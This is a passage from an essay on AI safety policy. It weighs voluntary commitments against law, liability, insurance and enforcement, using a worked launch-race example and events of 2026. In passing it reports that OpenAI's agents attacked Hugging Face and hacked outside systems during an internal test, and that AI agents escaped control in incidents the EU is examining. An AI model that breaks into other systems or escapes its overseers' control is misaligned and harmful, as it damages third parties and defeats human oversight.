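Both companies would be slightly better off if both waited. But whatever its rival does, each gains $140 million by launching on time, so neither waits. A promise to test thoroughly doesn't change these numbers. To make a company wait, something has to add at least $140 million to the cost of launching on time.

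The companies could agree to wait together, but competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talk of a joint delay. A law requiring every developer to finish its tests would avoid this problem, because developers would not need to make agreements with their rivals.

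Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the example, but the halt came two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On the day Altman spoke, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. The halt therefore doesn't show that a company would pause before a public scandal.

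### What might take the place of penalties

People who trust voluntary promises usually expect a company that breaks them to be punished through its reputation, customers, insurers, government contracts or lawsuits. In the example, these penalties would together have to raise the harm that the developer bears from $60 million to $200 million.

Reputation gives companies a reason to keep their promises only where people can see what they have done. Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported what its models could do, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its weights. Few customers would notice that the others had not shown this. Reputation matters more after an accident, when journalists and politicians are paying attention, but that is too late to prevent the harm.

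Customers have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data, but much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test in July, a firm that used ChatGPT to draft letters lost little or nothing. Customers may therefore push developers towards reliable products without doing much about the dangers that led governments to set thresholds.

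An insurer has its own money at stake and could refuse to cover a developer that has not been audited. But it cares only about losses it might have to pay. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish an accident that costs $1 billion from one that costs $100 billion. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes.

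A government can require an audit in a contract without passing a new law. The requirement affects only companies that want the contract, and the government also wants the most capable model it can get. On the day of the accord, Trump said that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. An official who delayed a purchase to wait for an audit might get little support.

Liability comes closest to solving the problem, because it can make a developer pay for harm to strangers. The developer in the example would wait if a court could make it pay for all $300 million of harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the accord that reducing the risks would take robust liability and regulation, and a change in the race between developers. In practice, though, a victim has to show which model caused the harm and that the developer was at fault. Hugging Face knew whose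 agents had attacked it, but someone harmed by a criminal using a chatbot might never learn that a model was involved. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

Of these five pressures, liability is the only one that could plausibly make up the missing $140 million alone, and it is binding law.

### Enforcement so far

Laws can also go unenforced. The EU began enforcement on 2 August 2026 with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit. The Commission has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped control. As of early December, it does not seem to have fined a provider or ordered one to restrict or withdraw a model.

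California took OpenAI to court on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. The court has not yet decided the case, and California does not appear to have obtained a penalty under SB 53 from any developer.

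The Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's defence before it can impose a fine, so four months is too short to conclude that the EU will not use its powers. The delay does show that enforcement moves more slowly than the industry. The most drastic intervention of 2026, the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, relied on neither an AI safety law nor a voluntary commitment.

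### Whether weak law does better

A small chance of a large fine can affect a company's decision. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million. If it would owe the full amount for skipping the tests in the example, a 23 per cent chance of being caught and fined would add the missing $140 million in expected fines. A 10 per cent chance would add only $60 million, but liability might supply the rest. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference even if the state caught every offender.

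Wang and colleagues caution that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules for AI work better. The best comparison so far is probably on training data, which the largest developers barely described when disclosure was voluntary. As enforcement approached, many more providers published the training data summary that the EU requires, although the Commission had not fined anyone.

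A legal duty also applies to companies that would never have volunteered. Meta did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Regulators can also require companies to answer their questions. METR could investigate OpenAI only by invitation and on agreed terms, whereas the Commission can investigate without the company's consent.

A law doesn't help if nobody checks which companies it covers. The earlier New York rule, for example, left companies to judge for themselves whether it applied to them. Such a law may be worse than a specific promise with a date, because the public is likely to assume that someone is enforcing it.

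Under the White House accord, six companies promised to let outside auditors examine their controls. If they do, they will go further than either American state law requires. California's law could make part of this promise enforceable, because a large developer that wrote the accord's outside audit into its published safety framework would break state law if it then failed to carry one out.

Six companies could do this voluntarily in January. Congress would have to turn the accord into law to bind Microsoft, Amazon and any developer that prefers not to sign.
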